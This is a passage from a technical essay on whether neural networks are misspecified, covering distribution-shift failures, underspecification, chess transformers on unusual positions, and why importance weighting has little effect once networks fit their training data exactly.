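The same difficulty applies to the coin experiments. A Bayesian who expected the coin to change would discount old flips, as Gupta and colleagues' models did. One who considered only coins with a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of heads would overshoot on a 75 per cent coin, as Samanta and colleagues' larger models did. Such results can show that a model doesn't update like a Bayesian with a uniform prior over coins, but not whether it has the wrong hypotheses or doesn't use Bayes' rule at all. The mismatch tests on artificial families avoid this problem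 because the training data fix the hypotheses in advance.

Bohren and Hauser, in *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show that a misspecified model amounts to an updating rule plus a forecast of one's own future beliefs. When the two are compatible, they determine the model uniquely. Such forecasts are hard to get from people, but a language model produces them whenever it generates a continuation.

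This suggests a way to test whether the discounting of old flips is Bayesian. A Bayesian who expected the coin's bias to keep changing would generate long sequences in which the frequency of heads keeps changing. A forecaster that only applies the discounted update to its own output would eventually generate only heads or only tails, because its forecast can settle only at a probability of 0 or 1.

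## What failures under distribution shift show

On photographs, medical scans and everyday questions, the usual evidence of misspecification is that networks lose accuracy when their inputs change. The argument goes roughly like this:

- Networks get systematically worse on inputs unlike those in their training data.
- A well-specified learner wouldn't, because a rule that is true of the old inputs is also true of the new ones.
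- So networks are misspecified.

Many measurements support the first premise. The second holds only under conditions like those in the covariate-shift theorems. Without them, a learner whose hypothesis class contains the truth can still fail. Several hypotheses may fit its training data but disagree on the new inputs, or it may have too few examples to find the true one. The relation between input and output may change, so that a rule it learned correctly no longer holds. The new inputs may also be harder for any learner to predict. If half of the new photographs are too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will get a quarter of the whole set wrong.

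### Accuracy on new test sets

The best-known measurement uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and for ImageNet a straight line described the results well:

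new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was ten points better on the old test was therefore about eleven points better on the new one.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines for many other shifts, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of place or hospital. The relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides. It also weakens as the images become less like the originals. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the re-collected photographs, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

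Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when training data has wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on new data. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift, so this kind of failure can occur even when the model can express the true function.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, repeated the same training with different random seeds, which determine arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The resulting networks had about the same accuracy on ordinary test data but could behave very differently on "stress tests", which use altered or unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found this underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing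 and predictions from health records.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Current language models can also fail on questions close to ones they answer correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, and with four attempts they succeeded at least once on every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, their average fell to 86 per cent.

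Some of this fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 per cent of the time. The occasional successes suggest that the models can usually represent the right answer but give it too little probability. However, a model can also guess a small number of mugs correctly, which weakens this evidence.

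Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The networks may encode images too crudely, in which case their hypothesis class is too small in that respect, or their training may have included too few images of the right kind. The error rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed on it in a trial.

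An average score doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or uses it unreliably. Suppose every question comes in five wordings and two models each answer 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. The first might answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while the second answers every question correctly in four of its five wordings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports how errors are spread across questions and wordings for more than twenty models on six benchmarks. For the second model, a failure on one wording is poor evidence that the answer lies outside its class.

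### Legal moves and good moves

Chess allows a cleaner test, because a program can check every move and the experimenters know which positions they left out of training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, rates best. They removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions because these had unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, which arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They tested the network on positions of this kind and on others that it could not have seen. The figures are percentages.

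| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| More pieces of one type than a side starts with | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

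The rules carried over to new positions much better than the strategy did, probably because a few squares usually determine whether a move is legal, while its quality can depend on the whole board. On the unusual puzzles, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king. To detect a pin, the network has to account for more than the piece being moved.

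Agreement with Stockfish somewhat overstates the loss of strategy, because a starting position usually has several good moves, while a puzzle often has only one. Full games avoid this problem. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. On the website Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, its ratings were almost the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that being unable to use memorized openings weakens people more than it weakens Stockfish. The 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, also concludes that the network follows rules robustly but is more limited in strategy.

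### Experiments that separate the causes

Accuracy alone isn't enough to determine why a network fails. An experimenter can learn more by training on the new inputs, retraining with other random seeds, or giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. The table lists what each experiment should show if a failure has a single cause and the network doesn't fit its training data exactly.

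| Cause of the failure | One network trained on old and new inputs | New random seeds | More weight on examples like the new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis class is too small | Still fails on some inputs | All runs fail in the same way | The solution changes |
| The old inputs leave the truth open | Succeeds | Runs often disagree on the new inputs | Little change |
| Too few examples | Improves, as it would with more old data | Runs disagree, but less as data accumulate | Mostly adds noise |
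| The input–output relation changes | Succeeds only if the input shows which relation applies | All runs fail in the same way | No help |
| The new inputs are harder for everyone | Errors remain | Runs have similar accuracy | Little change |

If a network succeeds after training on the new inputs, its architecture can represent a good solution for them. To show that it can represent one solution for both the old and new inputs, the network must also stay accurate on the old ones. For example, when the earlier learner fits a straight line to y = x² on either [0, 1] or [1, 2] alone, its mean squared error on that interval is 0.0056. When it trains on both intervals together, its error on each is 0.089, sixteen times as large, and only this joint training reveals that no straight line is the true function.

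A failure after joint training is harder to interpret, because the class may contain a solution that training can't find, as with parity. A version of the experiment that takes less compute retrains only the network's last layer. According to *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024), earlier work has established that this is enough when the shift only changes the proportions of different groups in the data. If so, the other layers already extract the information the network needs, and a lack of capacity didn't cause the original failure.

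Retraining with different random seeds can distinguish two failures that look identical in a single run. With c = 2, the earlier learner with an undetermined parameter c did about as badly on [1, 2] as the straight line fitted on [0, 1]. With enough data, the line is the same in every run. The other learner starts from a new c each time, so its error might be 0.08 in one run (c = 0.5) and 3 in the next (c = −3). D'Amour and colleagues likewise treat variation between seeds, rather than a uniform loss of accuracy, as the sign of underspecification.

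However, agreement between seeds doesn't rule out underspecification. Weight decay would shrink c to zero in every run. Zero happens to be the right value here, but training can just as consistently arrive at a wrong function that fits the data.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds that when networks' accuracy under shift is linearly related to their accuracy on the original distribution, the agreement between pairs of networks also follows a linear relationship. Networks that become less accurate on new inputs therefore agree with one another less. If they had all converged on the same wrong function, they would have kept agreeing as their accuracy fell. So at least part of the lost accuracy seems to come from something the training data did not determine, though the networks compared may also differ in architecture.

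### Importance weighting when the fit is exact

Importance weighting seems to be the most direct test of misspecification, because with enough data it should change the solution only if the truth is outside the model class.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared.

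Changing the weights made about as little difference as changing the seed. On a typical test image, 82 per cent of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their seed. The 82 per cent is slightly inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine seeds. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, but only after more than 100 passes through the data. Such models are usually trained for three or four passes, so weights can still matter in normal practice.

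At first sight, these results suggest that deep networks are well-specified. But an exact fit to the training data produces the same effect whether or not the class contains the truth. Suppose each photograph is a single number, the rightmost cat is at 0 and the leftmost dog at 2. The network gives input x the score θ(x − s), where s is the boundary, and calls it a dog if the score is positive. For examples well on the right side, log loss is close to an exponential function of the score. If dogs have weight w, the loss on these two examples is therefore about

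e^(−θs) + w e^(−θ(2 − s))

For a given slope θ, this is smallest at

s = 1 − ln w / (2θ)

With w = 256, the boundary is at 0.45 for θ = 5 and at 0.94 for θ = 50. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, a steeper slope reduces the loss on every example, so training keeps increasing θ and the boundary approaches 1, halfway between the nearest cat and the nearest dog. This limit doesn't depend on the weights, and calculating it doesn't require the true source.

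*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers in general. If a boundary can separate the classes, training converges to the one farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the importance weights. The difference from that boundary shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, which helps explain why the effect of weighting fades so slowly.

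Byrd and Lipton anticipated the objection that their networks might be well-specified. They flipped 5 per cent of the training labels in each class, so that cats and dogs no longer had a perfect boundary. The networks still fitted every label, and weighting still made little difference. But weighting should have changed the predictions here, even for a model that gave the true label probabilities. A photograph that looks like a cat now has a 5 per cent chance of the label "dog". If dogs count 256 times as much, the weighted odds of "dog" are 256 × 0.05 to 0.95, or about 13 to 1, so the best prediction for every photograph is "dog".

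Weighting therefore had almost no effect, even though both a well-specified and a misspecified learner should have responded to it. So we can't use this test to learn about the hypothesis class of networks that fit their training set exactly. Removing examples did change the predictions, probably because it changes which examples lie nearest the decision boundary.

### Later work on importance weighting

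Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function. Log loss falls exponentially on well-classified examples, which is why a weight of 256 only shifts a score by ln 256 ≈ 5.5. They propose losses that fall more slowly. In the example with cats and dogs, if the loss is one divided by the size of a correct score, the best boundary is at

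s = 2 / (1 + √w)

For w = 256 this is 0.12, no matter how steep the slope becomes. In experiments on images, a loss of this kind improved test accuracy by up to 9 per cent over weighted log loss.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that weights also become irrelevant for squared error, which has no exponential tail, so the loss function isn't the whole explanation. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one point that such steps can reach fits every label exactly, and the weights affect only the route to it.

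Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks and to methods that adjust the weights on training examples as training proceeds. Penalties on large parameters help only if they are strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. This may be why reweighting methods mostly failed to beat plain training on real shifts in the comparisons the paper cites.

Weighting becomes informative again when the network can't fit its data exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that the weights then determine the solution on the part of the data that no boundary can separate. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of weighting fades on separable data, and that on inseparable data weighting affects misspecified and correctly specified models differently. Large language models also stay far from an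 exact fit during pretraining, so the test should be more informative for them than it was for Byrd and Lipton's classifiers.

Even then, a change in the solution doesn't prove that the class is too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the retraining of a last layer, where the data often aren't separable. In their theory, each class is a round cloud of points, so the best boundary is a flat surface that the layer can represent. They look for the weight on the rarer class that makes the error rates of the two classes equal. If π is the share of the rarer class and δ the number of features per example, that weight is

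(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ / (2π − δ)

For π = 0.2 and unlimited data (δ = 0), the weight is 4, the usual ratio of the class sizes. With δ = 0.2 it is 7, and if δ exceeds 0.4, no weight equalizes the error rates. Weighting changes the result here because the classes count differently in the goal than in the training data, and the data are limited. A test of misspecification should therefore weight examples by input, not label, and use enough data that chance can't explain the change.

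Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that most studies of very flexible models assume the truth is in the model class, so these studies can't settle the matter either. Weighting can still help in practice. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) calculates weights from a network's learned features, and this method had the highest average accuracy on the new inputs among four variants tested on six datasets.

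### Three failures and their likely causes

The chess network's failures probably have more than one cause. In Horde, a variant of chess, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network made legal moves 96 per cent of the time, but it came last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a program built for such variants. Black has a different goal than in standard chess, which changes the relation between board and best move. Even a network that predicted the training labels perfectly could therefore play Horde badly.

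That can't be the main problem when the network plays White, because White's goal is still checkmate. The network won only 31 of 250 games as White, compared with 76 of 250 as Black. Black has a slight advantage in Horde, but it seems too small to account for the difference. The unfamiliar boards probably caused much of the network's poor performance as White.

Boards crowded with knights keep the rules and goals of standard chess, so the main candidate explanations for failures there are underspecification and a model class that is too small. Mészáros and colleagues could test whether the class is too small by restoring the 2.5 million removed positions and retraining. If the new network played as well with three queens as with one, the architecture did not limit the original network's play on those boards. Testing the boards with many knights would require adding training positions of that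 kind.

The lost accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet photographs has a simpler explanation, which is that a larger share of them are hard. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new images. Suppose a network gets 90 per cent of easy photographs right and 50 per cent of hard ones. If the share of hard photographs rises from 20 to 50 per cent, its accuracy falls from 82 to 70 per cent, although it is as good as before on each kind. Such a fall is no additional evidence of misspecification, because whatever makes hard photographs hard, whether ambiguity, too few training examples or a limit of the architecture, had already caused errors on the original test.

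But difficulty doesn't explain the loss of accuracy under every shift. *OODBench* (2026) compares how vision-language models lose accuracy on shifted images and on images that are hard but not shifted. The two patterns of losses had a correlation of −0.65, whereas the losses on 1,000 resampled sets of hard images all had correlations above 0.9 with the losses on a reference set of hard images.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a medical case in which the relation between input and label changes. A network that diagnosed skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they already consider cancerous. In the training photographs, the marks carried information about the diagnosis, possibly including some that wasn't visible in the lesion itself. They would be absent if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Retraining with other seeds should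 produce the same mistake, because using the marks is correct for the training data. A forecaster who knew the training distribution exactly would also have used them, so one would expect this failure from a network that had learned that distribution correctly.
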